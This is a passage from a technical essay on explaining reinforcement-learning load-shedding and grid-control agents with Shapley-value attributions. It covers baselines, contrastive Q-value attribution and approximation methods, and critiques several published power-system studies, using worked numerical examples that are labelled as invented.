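A is worth 3 or 4 points when B is unknown but only 1 point when B is known, because neighbouring voltages carry much the same information. If the analyst leaves B off the list and treats it as absent throughout, only four coalitions remain, with values −2, 1, −1 and 3, and the scores become 3.5 for A and 1.5 for T. Neither the network nor the state of the grid has changed, but A's score has risen by more than half because the calculation no longer counts a largely redundant neighbour. A reader who sees only the 3.5 might conclude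 that the controller relies heavily on a single sensor, although it would have preferred shedding almost as strongly without that sensor.

One remedy is to score A and B together as a single "local voltage" feature. The pair then gets 4.5 and T gets 1.5, which avoids dividing the credit between two near-copies. But the result no longer shows whether the controller uses one sensor more than the other.

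### Which output to explain

For a Q-network, the obvious output to attribute is the Q-value of the chosen action, but it is easy to misread. It estimates all future reward, and low voltage reduces the future reward of every action. In the load-shedding agent of Huang and colleagues, every reward term is a penalty, so a deep voltage sag should lower all eight Q-values together. The attribution scores for any one Q-value will therefore largely reflect how bad the situation is, whichever action the controller takes.

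Explaining the difference between two Q-values removes what they have in common. By linearity, with weights of 1 and −1,

$$\phi_i(Q_{\text{shed}} - Q_{\text{wait}}) = \phi_i(Q_{\text{shed}}) - \phi_i(Q_{\text{wait}})$$

An analyst can therefore attribute each Q-value separately and subtract the scores. The result is the contrastive attribution. To continue the invented example, suppose the attributions of the two Q-values are these:

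| Input | Score for Q(shed) | Score for Q(wait) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage A | −4.00 | −6.17 | 2.17 |
| Voltage B | −4.00 | −6.17 | 2.17 |
| Time since fault T | −2.00 | −3.67 | 1.67 |
| Sum (before rounding) | −10 | −16 | 6 |

All three scores for Q(shed) are negative, but the low voltages lower Q(wait) even more, so they count in favour of shedding. An engineer who looked only at the scores for Q(shed) would conclude the opposite.

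The subtraction is valid only if both attributions use the same baseline. If the analyst compares Q(shed) with a healthy grid and Q(wait) with an average fault, the differences add up to a number that does not describe the change in the controller's preference between any two situations. For the same reason, software that estimates the scores by random sampling should use the same samples for both actions.

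With eight actions, the analyst also has to choose which alternative to compare with the controller's action. Comparing "shed at bus 7" with "shed nothing" explains why the controller disconnected any customers, while comparing it with "shed at bus 18" explains why it disconnected customers at bus 7 rather than those at bus 18.

An analyst can also explain the probability of an action. This suits controllers that choose at random among actions, but it also works for a Q-network, which gives its top action a probability of 1. If the network sheds load at bus 7 in 10% of the baseline states, the scores for a state in which it does so will sum to 0.9. These scores explain the choice but not its margin, so a lead of 0.01 points looks the same as a lead of 40 points. An analyst should not attribute the number that the software uses to label the action. If the labels run from 0 to 7, the calculation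 will average labels 2 and 6 to get 4, which stands for a different combination of buses. Beechey and colleagues point out this flaw in some earlier applications of SHAP to discrete actions.

For a controller that outputs a voltage set point, the analyst can attribute the set point directly. If it is 1.03 p.u. now and 1.00 p.u. in the baseline, the scores sum to 0.03 p.u. and are in a unit that engineers already use. When the policy draws its set point from a bell curve, Beechey and colleagues attribute the centre of the curve. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the width of the curve can also depend on the measurements, and these scores do not explain the width.

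In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to explaining actions, arguing that matching a network's actions explains the network and not the agent, whose purpose is to earn reward. In their example, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, so explaining why the value was exactly 0.12 may highlight irrelevant parts of the scene. They instead trained a second agent to find the parts of the input that preserve the reward, and tested this method on Atari games and a driving simulator, where the inputs are images.

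The same could happen with set points of 1.030 and 1.028 p.u. if both keep every bus within limits. But an assessor who has to approve a neural network needs to know what changes its output, even if the change doesn't affect the reward. The objection matters more for someone who wants to know why an action was good.

### Which baseline to compare with

The simplest baseline is a single state, such as a healthy grid with every voltage at 1.0 p.u. and all load connected. The scores then explain why the controller acted when it would not have acted in normal conditions. To explain why it acted now rather than one step earlier, the analyst can use the previous step as the baseline. The analyst can also average over many states. Beechey and colleagues use the states the controller encounters under its own policy, weighted by how often they occur.

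For load shedding, that average depends heavily on where the states come from. A load-shedding agent trains on simulated faults, whereas a real grid spends nearly all its time without a fault. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the preference for shedding grows by 1 point for every 0.01 p.u. that a voltage falls. A voltage of 0.85 p.u. then scores +15 against a healthy grid at 1.00 p.u., but −5 against an average post-fault state in which that voltage is 0.80 p.u. Both scores are correct, because 0.85 p.u. is low for a healthy grid and fairly good for one that has just had a short circuit. Readers therefore need the baseline to interpret a published score, or even its sign.

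Zero is a poor baseline for voltage, although software often fills gaps with zeros. Beechey and colleagues advise against placeholders for post hoc explanation, since a controller that did not train with a marker for missing data has no reason to read a placeholder that way. The mistake would be serious on a power grid, where a voltage of zero means a dead bus.

The baseline also limits how an assessor can summarise many attributions. Beechey and colleagues prove that if the baseline is the average over the states a controller encounters, and absent features follow their usual relationship to the known ones, then each feature's average score over those states is exactly zero. Because the positive and negative scores cancel, an assessor who averaged the attributions of thousands of decisions this way would find that no sensor mattered. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids the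 problem, as does summarising only the states in which the controller shed load.

### What an absent measurement means

The formula needs the controller's output when only some of its measurements are available, but a network with 110 inputs always requires 110 numbers, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. Neighbouring voltages rise and fall together, so the choice of values matters, and it is unclear which to use. If voltage A is at 0.80 p.u. and voltage B is missing, the analyst could fill in any value B ever takes, or only a value it takes when A is at 0.80.

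The marginal version uses any value. It replaces the absent measurements with those from randomly drawn baseline states and ignores the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\big]$$

Here *f* is the network's output, *x*<sub>C</sub> stands for the present values of the known measurements and *X*<sub>C̄</sub> for the randomly drawn values of the others. The conditional version draws only from states that agree with what is known:

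$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big]$$

Causal versions of Shapley attribution add information about which measurements influence which others. Beechey and colleagues describe one, by Frye and co-workers, that changes the Shapley sum so that credit otherwise shared between a cause and its effects goes to the cause.

An extreme case shows how much these can differ. A controller outputs voltage A and never uses voltage B, but B always equals A. Both are now 0.80 p.u., and each has an average of 1.00 p.u.

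| Version | Rule | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Draw the absent voltage from all states | −0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | Draw it from states that match the known voltage | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Causal, if A drives B | As conditional, but always reveal A first | −0.20 | 0 |
| Causal, if B drives A | As conditional, but always reveal B first | 0 | −0.20 |

The marginal version identifies the input that the network uses. But it feeds the network combinations such as 0.80 p.u. at one bus and 1.00 p.u. at a neighboring bus, which the physics of the grid may rule out and which were absent from the training data, so the network's output may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for this reason. They add that a zero score for an unused input has little practical value, since trained neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree.

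The marginal version is more useful for assessing a grid controller than they allow. When the sensor at bus B fails and keeps reporting 1.00 p.u., the "impossible" combination does reach the controller. The marginal score indicates how the controller would respond, whereas the conditional score spreads the credit over both sensors and hides the controller's dependence on one. The conditional version is better for an analyst who wants to know what information about the grid lay behind a command.

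The conditional version is also harder to compute. Voltages are continuous, so hardly any recorded state will match the known voltages exactly, and the analyst has to model how all the measurements are related. Many of the load-shedding agent's 110 inputs are related, because they include ten successive readings of each voltage and the voltages on both sides of the same transformer.

A causal version could resolve some of this by using the time order of the readings to credit the one at which a voltage first sagged. It helps less with neighbouring buses. If two voltages sag because of a short circuit elsewhere, neither causes the other, and the short circuit is not among the controller's inputs. The last two rows of the table show that the wrong causal assumption can give all the credit to a sensor that the controller ignores.

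### Approximations and what they cost

Three inputs form eight coalitions, but 110 inputs form about 1.3 × 10³³, so no computer can evaluate the formula exactly. The simplest approximation is random sampling. The software picks a random ordering of the inputs and a random baseline state, switches the inputs one by one from their baseline values to their present ones, and records how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this many times and averages the changes for each input.

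For the load-shedding agent, one ordering takes 111 evaluations of the network, and a thousand orderings take 111,000. Each evaluation uses about 96,000 weights, so the total is about 10 billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do these in roughly a second, which is fast enough for analysis after the event. The networks in this field are small, and the difficult part of attributing their decisions is deciding what the scores should mean.

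KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the scores at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{C} w(C)\Big(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *C* runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one. The scores must sum to the output minus the baseline output. KernelSHAP fits scores that predict each coalition's value by addition. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, which best isolate the effect of a single input. In the worked example, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, and the fit again returns 2.17, 2.17 and 1.67.

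With 110 inputs, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions. Using 2,000 coalitions with 100 baseline states each would take 200,000 evaluations. KernelSHAP doesn't need the network's weights, so an assessor could use it on a vendor's sealed controller if the controller outputs its Q-values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) notes that SHAP, the software package that made these methods popular, uses the marginal version of absence. Anyone who applies SHAP to a grid controller with the package's standard settings therefore treats correlated voltages as independent, whether or not they mean to.

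DeepSHAP is faster but requires the network's weights. It runs the network once on the present state and once on a baseline state, then works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's change among the units that feed it. For example, a unit might output zero until its total input exceeds zero and then output that total. If its total input rises from −2 in the baseline to 4 now, its output rises from 0 to 4. If voltage A accounts for 5 of the increase in input and voltage B for 1, DeepSHAP divides the 4 in the same proportion, giving A 3.33 and B 0.67.

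The exact Shapley values are 3.5 and 0.5, because B alone could not have activated the unit. Such errors can accumulate over the layers, though the scores still add up to the correct total. The software averages the result over a set of baseline states, which takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per state. For a network with 110 inputs, DeepSHAP is perhaps a second faster per decision than sampling, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer it unless there are many thousands of decisions to explain.

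A plain gradient takes even less computation, since it needs only one backward pass and no baseline. It gives the rate at which the output would change with each measurement, but only for very small changes. Where the network's response is locally flat, the gradient is zero, even if a healthy voltage at the measured bus would have reversed the decision. Gradients also do not generally sum to a quantity an engineer would recognise. Yang and colleagues call such methods simple and efficient but warn that their interpretations may not be trustworthy.

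Grouping the inputs is another way to reduce the computation. If the analyst treats the ten readings of each quantity as one input, the load-shedding agent has eleven inputs and 2,048 coalitions, few enough to evaluate every one. Eleven scores are also much easier to read than 110. Beechey and colleagues recommend groups for problems with thousands of features, but grouping seems a sensible default even for a hundred.

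### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

By 2023 several teams had applied SHAP to reinforcement learning for tasks such as controlling traffic signals, drones and power systems. Beechey and colleagues argued that these uses were "incorrect or incomplete". They said that attributions of a policy and of a value function explain different things, and that neither shows which features help an agent perform well.

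They support their case against value functions with small examples that a reader can check by hand. In one, an agent moves on a two-row grid of squares, and the best move is always north. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10, so Q(north) is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper. If the agent knows nothing about its position, the average estimate is 8.5, so the row coordinate scores −0.5 in the lower row. The score is nonzero because the row helps predict the reward, but the agent would move north and collect the same reward whether or not it knew its row.

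Noughts and crosses is the opposite case. When an agent must block its opponent or lose, the opponent's two marks are clearly important. But a perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function is zero in every position and all nine squares score zero.

Attributing the policy avoids both errors, but Beechey and colleagues call it incomplete because a feature can determine an action without affecting how well the agent does. In their 2025 paper, they therefore distinguish three things to explain. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. Outcomes are the consequences of its actions, such as the reward it collects. Predictions are estimates of those consequences, made by the agent or an observer.

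They demonstrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction the car turns right, although turning left would have been just as short. The direction on that first sign gets three different scores:

| What the attribution explains | Score of the sign's direction | Reason |
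|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | +0.25 | The direction helps to settle the turn |
| Outcome: reward the car collects | 0 | Either turn leads to the goal equally fast |
| Prediction: estimate of that reward | −0.25 | This sign appears only far from the goal |

To compute an outcome score, the analyst lets the controller act on partial information in the state being explained and on full information in every other state, then measures how much reward it loses. This requires running the environment or training another network, because the controller's outputs do not include this loss.

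Even specialists can misinterpret the scores. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the scores of two coordinates in a taxi example from their 2023 paper, which gave a plausible explanation for the swapped order. They recommend treating any explanation of why a feature scored highly as a hypothesis to test.

### Training a network to produce the scores

Calculating these scores exactly is feasible only for small problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes FastSVERL, which trains additional networks to estimate them. It uses two networks to explain behaviour. The first receives states in which the software has overwritten some features with an impossible value, and it learns to predict the controller's action probabilities. Different states look identical once features are missing, so the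 network often cannot predict these probabilities correctly. Its best prediction is their average over those states, which is exactly the conditional value of the coalition. Using an impossible value is acceptable here because the network is trained with it.

The second network takes the complete state as input and is trained to output scores that satisfy the same least-squares condition as KernelSHAP. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features so that the scores sum to the required total. After training, the network can compute the scores for any state in a single pass.

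Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In one with eight features and 53 states, they could compute the exact answers, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, the two networks needed about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates, hardly more than with 24 features, but nobody could compute exact answers for comparison. A low error in the second network shows that its output is close to the first network's, which may be wrong. A variant that replaces the first network with randomly drawn matching states prevents the first network's errors from passing to the second, and it halved the total training time in the small version.

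Applying FastSVERL to a grid controller would take more work. Mastermind has discrete states, and Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous states as a key challenge because recorded experience covers them sparsely. A voltage-control agent with 300 to 500 inputs is also far larger than anything in these tests.

Retraining the agent would add to the work. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation alongside an agent that was still learning, its error rose sharply whenever the agent's behaviour changed quickly, unless they updated the explanation at least ten times for every agent update. The Zhangjiagang team retrained its agent twice a week, and the explanation would have needed updating and rechecking each time. For a fixed controller and a handful of events, ordinary sampling is simpler and easier to verify. FastSVERL would make more sense for explaining every decision in a very large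 test set.

### Grid studies that attribute a single Q-value

Beechey and colleagues list two papers by Ke Zhang and co-workers (2020, 2021) on emergency control of power systems among the works that apply SHAP to a value function. They classify these papers as explaining predictions, using the marginal version of absence. Any grid study that attributes only the Q-value of the chosen action also explains predictions. If the voltage at bus 7 gets a high score in Q(shed at bus 7), it changed the controller's estimate of future reward for that action by a large amount. It may have changed the estimate for every other action by the same amount, in which case it had no influence on the choice.

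The 2023 paper's further claim, that attributions of a value function have no relation to an agent's behaviour, is too strong for a Q-network, because the controller chooses its action by comparing these values. The contrastive attribution uses this comparison and needs almost no extra computation. A Q-network computes the values of all eight actions in one evaluation, so a study that reports scores for one Q-value already has the coalition values for the alternatives and could have reported the difference without running the network again.

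The criticism still partly applies to the contrastive attribution, as the agent in the two-row grid shows. A step sideways loses 1 point and leaves the agent in the same row, so north leads sideways by 1 point everywhere, and the misleading score for the row disappears. But assuming that a blocked move leaves the agent in place, north leads south by 1 point in the lower row and by 2 in the upper, so the row scores −0.5 again, even though north is still the best move in every square. The contrastive attribution explains the size of the controller's preference, which a measurement can change without changing the decision. To learn whether the decision would have been different, the analyst should also attribute the probability of the action.

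None of these scores shows that a measurement helped keep the power on. Showing that would take an outcome attribution, which requires a grid simulator. The computing time is manageable. Huang and colleagues' workstation ran about 16 simulated steps per second during training. At that rate, simulating five seconds of grid operation for each of the 2,048 coalitions of grouped inputs would take just under two hours per decision, and several times as long if the analyst repeats each run to average out randomness.

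The result could still mislead, because the definition withholds information only in the state being explained. The agent makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so if it fails to shed load at one step without a voltage reading, it will probably shed at the next, with little harm. Even a vital measurement could therefore score close to zero. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which withholds the feature in every state. That version is more useful for a load-shedding controller, since it measures how much worse the recovery would be if a sensor were unavailable for the whole event.

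## Explaining load-shedding decisions

Few researchers have computed feature attributions for a controller that can disconnect customers. The study that later grid papers build on first appeared in 2020. Its two best-documented successors concern slower decisions. In one, an agent shifts production between generators to relieve overloaded lines, and in the other, an agent divides a village's power among three groups of customers. Both studies include enough numbers to compare the explanations with what the agents did.

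### The first attributions for an emergency controller

In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (2022), Ke Zhang, Jun Jason Zhang and colleagues applied DeepSHAP, which works backwards through a network's layers, to a learned emergency controller. They presented an earlier version of this work at an IEEE conference in 2020.

*XRL-LLM* (2026), a paper on explaining voltage regulation, credits the study with pioneering this use of DeepSHAP and showing that the scores can reveal which grid measurements most influence the agent's emergency actions. Its brief description omits the test grid, the list of actions, the computing time and individual scores. On this evidence, DeepSHAP can rank an emergency controller's inputs, but it is unclear whether the ranking was right or whether an operator could have used it.

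*XRL-LLM* criticizes the study for leaving its scores as lists of numbers, which a utility engineer or regulator cannot easily interpret, and for not checking them against a physical simulation. The lack of simulation matters more for load shedding, because an analyst examining a past event has time to interpret numbers. An analyst can change one of the agent's inputs and see whether its decision changes, but voltages on a real grid never change one at a time. A simulation with a longer fault or more stalled motors produces a complete set of measurements that could occur together. If the agent's decision changes in such a simulation while the highest-scoring voltage hardly changes, the attribution has probably missed something.

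Attributing each Q-value separately also does not explain why the agent chose one action over another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about Shapley values for learned agents in general. It proposes two ways to compare the chosen action with an alternative: the difference between their Q-values and the difference between the values of the states they lead to.

For load shedding, an analyst would compare the value of the grid's state just after shedding at bus 7 with the value of its state just after waiting. These state values exclude the immediate penalty for disconnecting customers, which the Q-values include. With both sets of values, the analyst could tell whether the agent waited because of that penalty or because it expected shedding to improve voltage only a little. Only one of the two actions happens in a real event, so the analyst would have to simulate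 the other.

### Relieving overloaded lines on a 36-bus grid

A later study that Tianlu Gao, one of Ke Zhang's co-authors, also worked on gives far more detail. In *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a Q-network to relieve overloaded lines and explained its choices with a version of DeepSHAP. Eight of the nine authors worked for State Grid Hubei, a Chinese grid company, but the study used only simulations.

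The test grid has 36 substations, 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators. Every five minutes, the agent receives the active power of each component and the loading of each line as a fraction of its limit, 354 numbers in all. It chooses among 153 actions. One is to do nothing, and each of the others raises one generator's output and lowers another's by the same amount, between 1.4 and 10.5 MW. Li and colleagues include load shedding in their general formulation of the problem, but the agent they tested could not shed load.

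The agent trained on 2,000 one-day scenarios, each with a random line fault. The paper describes two of the 500 test scenarios in detail. In one, a fault overloaded line 25, and the agent changed generation, which brought every line below 71% of its limit. Line 25 received the highest attribution score, followed by line 24, which had been at 90% of its limit. In the other, the highest scores went to line 13, which was overloaded, and line 11, which was at 97% of its limit.

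These results are weak evidence of how the agent chose its action, even though they look sensible. The reward penalises overloaded and heavily loaded lines, which Li and colleagues say is why these lines dominate the scores. An overload lowers the expected reward of every action, so line 25 could score highly even if it did not affect which two generators the agent adjusted.

The network's design offers a simple remedy. It is a dueling network, in which one branch estimates the value *V* of the present state and another estimates the advantage *A* of each action in that state:

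$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

*V* is the same for all 153 actions, so it cancels when an analyst subtracts one Q-value from another:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = A(s,a) - A(s,a')$$

Li and colleagues attributed only the output for the best action, a change of generation. That output combines the general effect of an overload with the factors that favour this particular action. Subtracting the output for "do nothing" before attribution would have removed the general effect and shown why the change of generation was preferred.

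A related difficulty arises with generator 16, which was on standby in both scenarios and received a notable score in both. For the second scenario, Li and colleagues suggest that operators may need to consider raising its output. The score does not support that advice, because it reflects how the network responded to the generator producing nothing. The effect of starting the generator depends on where its power would flow, and an operator would need a power-flow calculation to find that out.

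The study also reports that DeepSHAP took 23 seconds and ordinary SHAP 11,592 seconds, a ratio of 504. However, the two runs did different amounts of work:

| | Ordinary SHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 300 | 50 |
| Share of states with a fault | 12% | 72% |
| Actions explained per state | 153 | 1 |
| Pairs of state and action | 45,900 | 50 |
| Total time | 11,592 s | 23 s |
| Time per pair | 0.25 s | 0.46 s |

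DeepSHAP explained 918 times fewer pairs, which could be the only reason it took less time. Comparing the time per pair would also be unfair, because some versions of SHAP compute the scores for all actions together. To measure how much faster DeepSHAP is, both methods would have to explain the same action in the same states. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary SHAP is too slow to explain corrective control, but their figures do not show this for a single decision.

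The smaller set of states also changed the meaning of the scores. Judging by the percentages, Li and colleagues kept all 36 fault states and dropped 250 of the 264 normal ones. This was reasonable because a grid is rarely in a faulted state, so a random sample contains few faults. But their method measures each input against the other states in the set. A fault's scores therefore mostly reflect how it differs from normal operation when the original set is used, and how it differs from other faults when the reduced set is used. This makes the reduced set better for explaining how the agent distinguishes between faults, but worse for explaining why it acted at all.

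To test accuracy, Li and colleagues compared the five highest-scoring inputs from each method for 100 states. On average, the two lists had 82.4% of their entries in common. Two random lists drawn from 177 inputs, the number given for this test, would share about 3%, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the worst case, though, the lists shared only two inputs, so two operators using different lists would each have looked at three components that the other didn't. The comparison also treats ordinary SHAP as correct, so it can't detect errors that both methods share. If both overstate the importance of the same line because they attribute a single Q-value, they will still agree about it.

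Li and colleagues warn that SHAP values do not establish causes, and they advise operators to check the values using their own knowledge of the grid or causal methods. They conclude that the explanations improve operators' trust, but they report no test with operators.

### Dividing scarce power in a microgrid

*Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* (Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, 2026) comes closer to load shedding, since its agent decides which customers get less power than they need. The agent controls a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own power sources, for a coastal village in Andhra Pradesh, India. The microgrid has solar panels, wind turbines and a 780 kWh battery. Its customers are in three priority groups, with essential services first, businesses second and agriculture last. The tests use weather data from Cyclone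 Laila in May 2010.

Once an hour, the agent sets how much the battery charges or discharges and what share of the available power each group receives. Its 30 inputs are the last five hourly values of the battery's charge, the three groups' demands, the renewable output, and the net energy, which is renewable output minus total demand. In the reward, unmet demand has a weight of 7 for essential services, 2 for businesses and 1 for agriculture. The last stage of training adds a reward for long battery life.

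Hourly allocation differs from protective shedding. The microgrid agent manages an energy shortage that may last for hours, and it can give a group more power in the next hour. Huang and colleagues' load-shedding agent has to stop a voltage collapse within a second and a half, and it makes 36,000 decisions for each one the microgrid agent makes. Because the microgrid agent receives no voltages or frequencies, its attributions cannot show how a controller would react to a fault. They are useful because they concern a choice between groups of customers and an operator has an hour to read them.

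Nejati Amiri and Guéniat used KernelSHAP on 5,000 states to find which inputs mattered overall. For individual decisions, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one state. They explained one hour in which the agent charged the battery, one in which it discharged the battery, and one in which it did neither.

In both methods' explanations, surplus energy and high renewable output favoured charging, as an engineer would expect. In the hour chosen for discharging, the main reasons in LIME's explanation were high essential demand and low net energy. Business demand strongly influenced the shares of all three groups. Agricultural demand had little influence even on agriculture's own share, which Nejati Amiri and Guéniat attribute to its low priority. They conclude that the agent had learned to put critical and semi-critical customers first.

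The amounts of unmet demand contradict part of that conclusion. The comparison below is with model predictive control, which optimises the next hours using a forecast, under the same uncertain weather:

| Customers | Learned agent, unmet demand | Model predictive control, unmet demand |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | 0 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Businesses | 35.96 kWh | 0.81 kWh |
| Agriculture | 1.59 kWh | 15.37 kWh |

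The agent protected essential services, but it took nearly all of the shortfall from businesses and almost none from agriculture, which had the lowest priority. Businesses use more energy, but they also lost a larger share of their demand over the nine days, roughly 2% compared with about 0.3% for agriculture. The agent had more agricultural load available to cut, since model predictive control cut nearly ten times as much of it. When shortfalls are weighted by priority, 2 for businesses and 1 for agriculture, the agent's total is more than four times that of model predictive control. This difference is hard to see in the overall resilience scores, 0.9956 for the agent and 0.9989 for model predictive control, because essential demand dominates the calculation.

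Business demand can therefore have a large effect on the shares even when businesses go short, so a high attribution score does not mean that a customer is protected. One likely cause of the shortages is the reward for battery life, which an operator could not identify from attribution scores for hourly measurements. The agent left no business demand unmet while it was trained to maximise resilience alone, but began to leave businesses short after the last stage of training added the battery reward. Its expected battery life under uncertain weather was 15.9 years, against 15.1 for model predictive control.

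The choice of output is a problem too. The agent produces a raw weight *w* for each group, and a formula called softmax converts the three weights into shares *f* that add up to 1:

$$f_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_1}+e^{w_2}+e^{w_3}}$$

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat computed SHAP values for the raw weights. If low renewable output raised all three weights by 0.3, its SHAP value would be 0.3 for each weight, yet every group would receive the same share as before. Explaining a single Q-value presents the same problem, and subtraction solves it here too. The difference *w*₂ − *w*₃ equals the logarithm of the ratio of businesses' share to agriculture's, so SHAP values for this difference would explain why one group received more than the other. Computing SHAP values for the shares themselves would also work.

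The inputs are also redundant, because net energy can be calculated from renewable output and the three demands. KernelSHAP normally varies the inputs independently, so it evaluates the network on hours with no renewable output and a large surplus, which never occurred in training. The network's outputs for these hours affect how credit is divided between net energy and the other four quantities, so a high score for net energy does not show that the agent ignores the individual demands. An analyst could avoid this problem by attributing decisions only to the independent quantities and recalculating net energy whenever one of them changes.

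Nejati Amiri and Guéniat take the agreement between SHAP and LIME as confirmation that the policy is robust and interpretable. The agreement is some evidence that neither result is an artifact of one algorithm. But both methods queried the same network with artificially altered inputs, so they can share the same errors, and neither measures whether the policy serves the right customers. Few microgrid studies explain their controllers. Of the 12 earlier papers in Nejati Amiri and Guéniat's comparison, only one did.

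### Explanations of stability predictors

A larger group of grid studies applies SHAP to neural networks that predict whether the grid will remain stable. Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Explainable machine learning*, trained neural networks to predict how frequency behaves at different places in a modified IEEE 39-bus system. Frequency can vary briefly between locations after a disturbance, and the growing share of generation connected through inverters makes this variation harder to analyse. They used SHAP to find the variables that affect the limits of stable operation, and derived simple rules that help an optimiser schedule generators safely. Time-domain simulations supported the choice of variables.

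In *Data-driven Method and Interpretability Analysis for Transient Voltage Stability Assessment*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) used measurements taken after a fault to predict whether voltage would remain stable. They tested their model, a set of decision trees, on a 39-bus grid and ranked its inputs by average absolute Shapley value.

The scores in both studies explain a predictor's forecast rather than an agent's choice of action, though their charts could look just like those for a load-shedding agent. If a predictor gives a high score to a low voltage at bus 7, that voltage raised the predicted risk of instability, but shedding load at bus 4 might still be the better response. A contrastive attribution of a load-shedding agent explains why the agent ranked shedding at bus 7 above shedding at bus 4, even if it misjudged the danger. Readers can usually tell the two kinds of attribution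 apart by what the scores add up to. A predictor's scores add up to the difference between two forecasts, such as a frequency in hertz or a probability of instability, while an agent's add up to a difference in an action's value or probability.

Engineers can still use a predictor's explanation to design a control action. *Online Critical Unit Detection and Power System Security Control* (2021) uses the importance of inputs in individual cases to identify the units most critical to system security. But the explanation then becomes part of the control method, so if the action disconnected customers, someone would still have to explain why the method chose them.

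No one seems to have applied feature attribution to a learned underfrequency controller either, although a more thorough search might find an example. Justin and Paternain trained such a controller for load shedding, and *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* describes one that combines staged load shedding with changes in generation and accounts for both frequency and voltage.

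An attribution for an underfrequency load-shedding controller would need to be read differently from one for undervoltage shedding. Frequency is nearly the same across the grid, so it can explain how much load the controller sheds but hardly explains where. If the controller chooses which buses to shed load at, that choice must depend mostly on other measurements, such as local voltages or power flows. For a controller that handles both problems, an attribution could help show whether low frequency or low voltage led it to disconnect customers.

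### What an engineer could check

Huang and colleagues' load-shedding agent suits this analysis well because it scores all eight actions and takes only eleven quantities as input. Suppose it sheds load at bus 7. An engineer could group the inputs by location and make two comparisons, using a healthy grid as the baseline. The scores below, in reward points, are invented.

| Inputs | Shed at bus 7 rather than nowhere | Shed at bus 7 rather than at bus 18 |
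|---|---|---|
| Voltages at bus 7 | +14 | +11 |
| Voltages at bus 8, next to bus 7 | +5 | +3 |
| Voltages at bus 4 | +3 | 0 |
| Voltages at bus 18 | +4 | −9 |
| Load still connected at all three controlled buses | −2 | +1 |
| Total | +24 | +6 |

This pattern would be reassuring because low voltage at any of the buses favours shedding, while the choice of bus 7 over bus 18 depends mainly on the voltages at those two buses. The −9 means that low voltage at bus 18 favoured shedding there instead. If the voltages at bus 18 had the largest positive score in the right-hand column, the engineer would need to find out why low voltage at bus 18 made the agent disconnect customers at bus 7.

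To decide which buses count as local, the engineer can disconnect 20% of the load at bus 7 in a simulation and record how much the voltage rises at each bus. This is a better guide than geography because electrical distance can differ from distance on a map. If the attribution does not match the simulation results, the agent is not necessarily wrong, since it may use the voltage at bus 8 as a substitute for the voltage at bus 7. But such an agent could fail after a line outage separates the two buses, so the engineer could add that outage to the tests.

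The recovery criterion depends on the time since the fault cleared, but the agent's inputs don't include that time and cover only the last second of measurements. The agent could learn to estimate it roughly from the fraction of load still connected at bus 18, because in training more load would usually have been shed later in an event. A high attribution score for that input in a decision about bus 7 would be a warning sign. The estimate would be wrong if load at bus 18 were already disconnected for maintenance when a fault occurred.

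When no load remains at bus 7, the designers know what the attribution should be. The reward penalises an order to shed load that is already gone, so the fraction of load still connected at bus 7 should count strongly against shedding there again. If that fraction's attribution is close to zero, either the agent has not learned the rule or the attribution method has failed to detect it. The engineer can tell which by setting the fraction back to 1 in the network's input and checking whether the Q-value for shedding at bus 7 changes.

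The engineer can use the ten successive readings of each voltage to check whether the agent distinguishes a rising voltage from a falling one. This requires two simulated events in which bus 7 is at 0.85 p.u., with the voltage rising in one and falling in the other, and the other conditions as similar as possible. When one event serves as the baseline for the other, the earlier readings should account for much of the difference in the agent's preference for shedding. If their attributions are close to zero, the agent may be reacting only to the present voltage and shedding load at a bus that is already recovering.

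A single example can pass these checks by chance, so the engineer should repeat them on all 462 test scenarios that required shedding. For every order to shed at bus 7, software could record whether the voltages at buses 7 and 8 had the largest combined score, and list the exceptions for a person to examine. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* converts an emergency-control agent into a decision tree, which is another way to get an overview.

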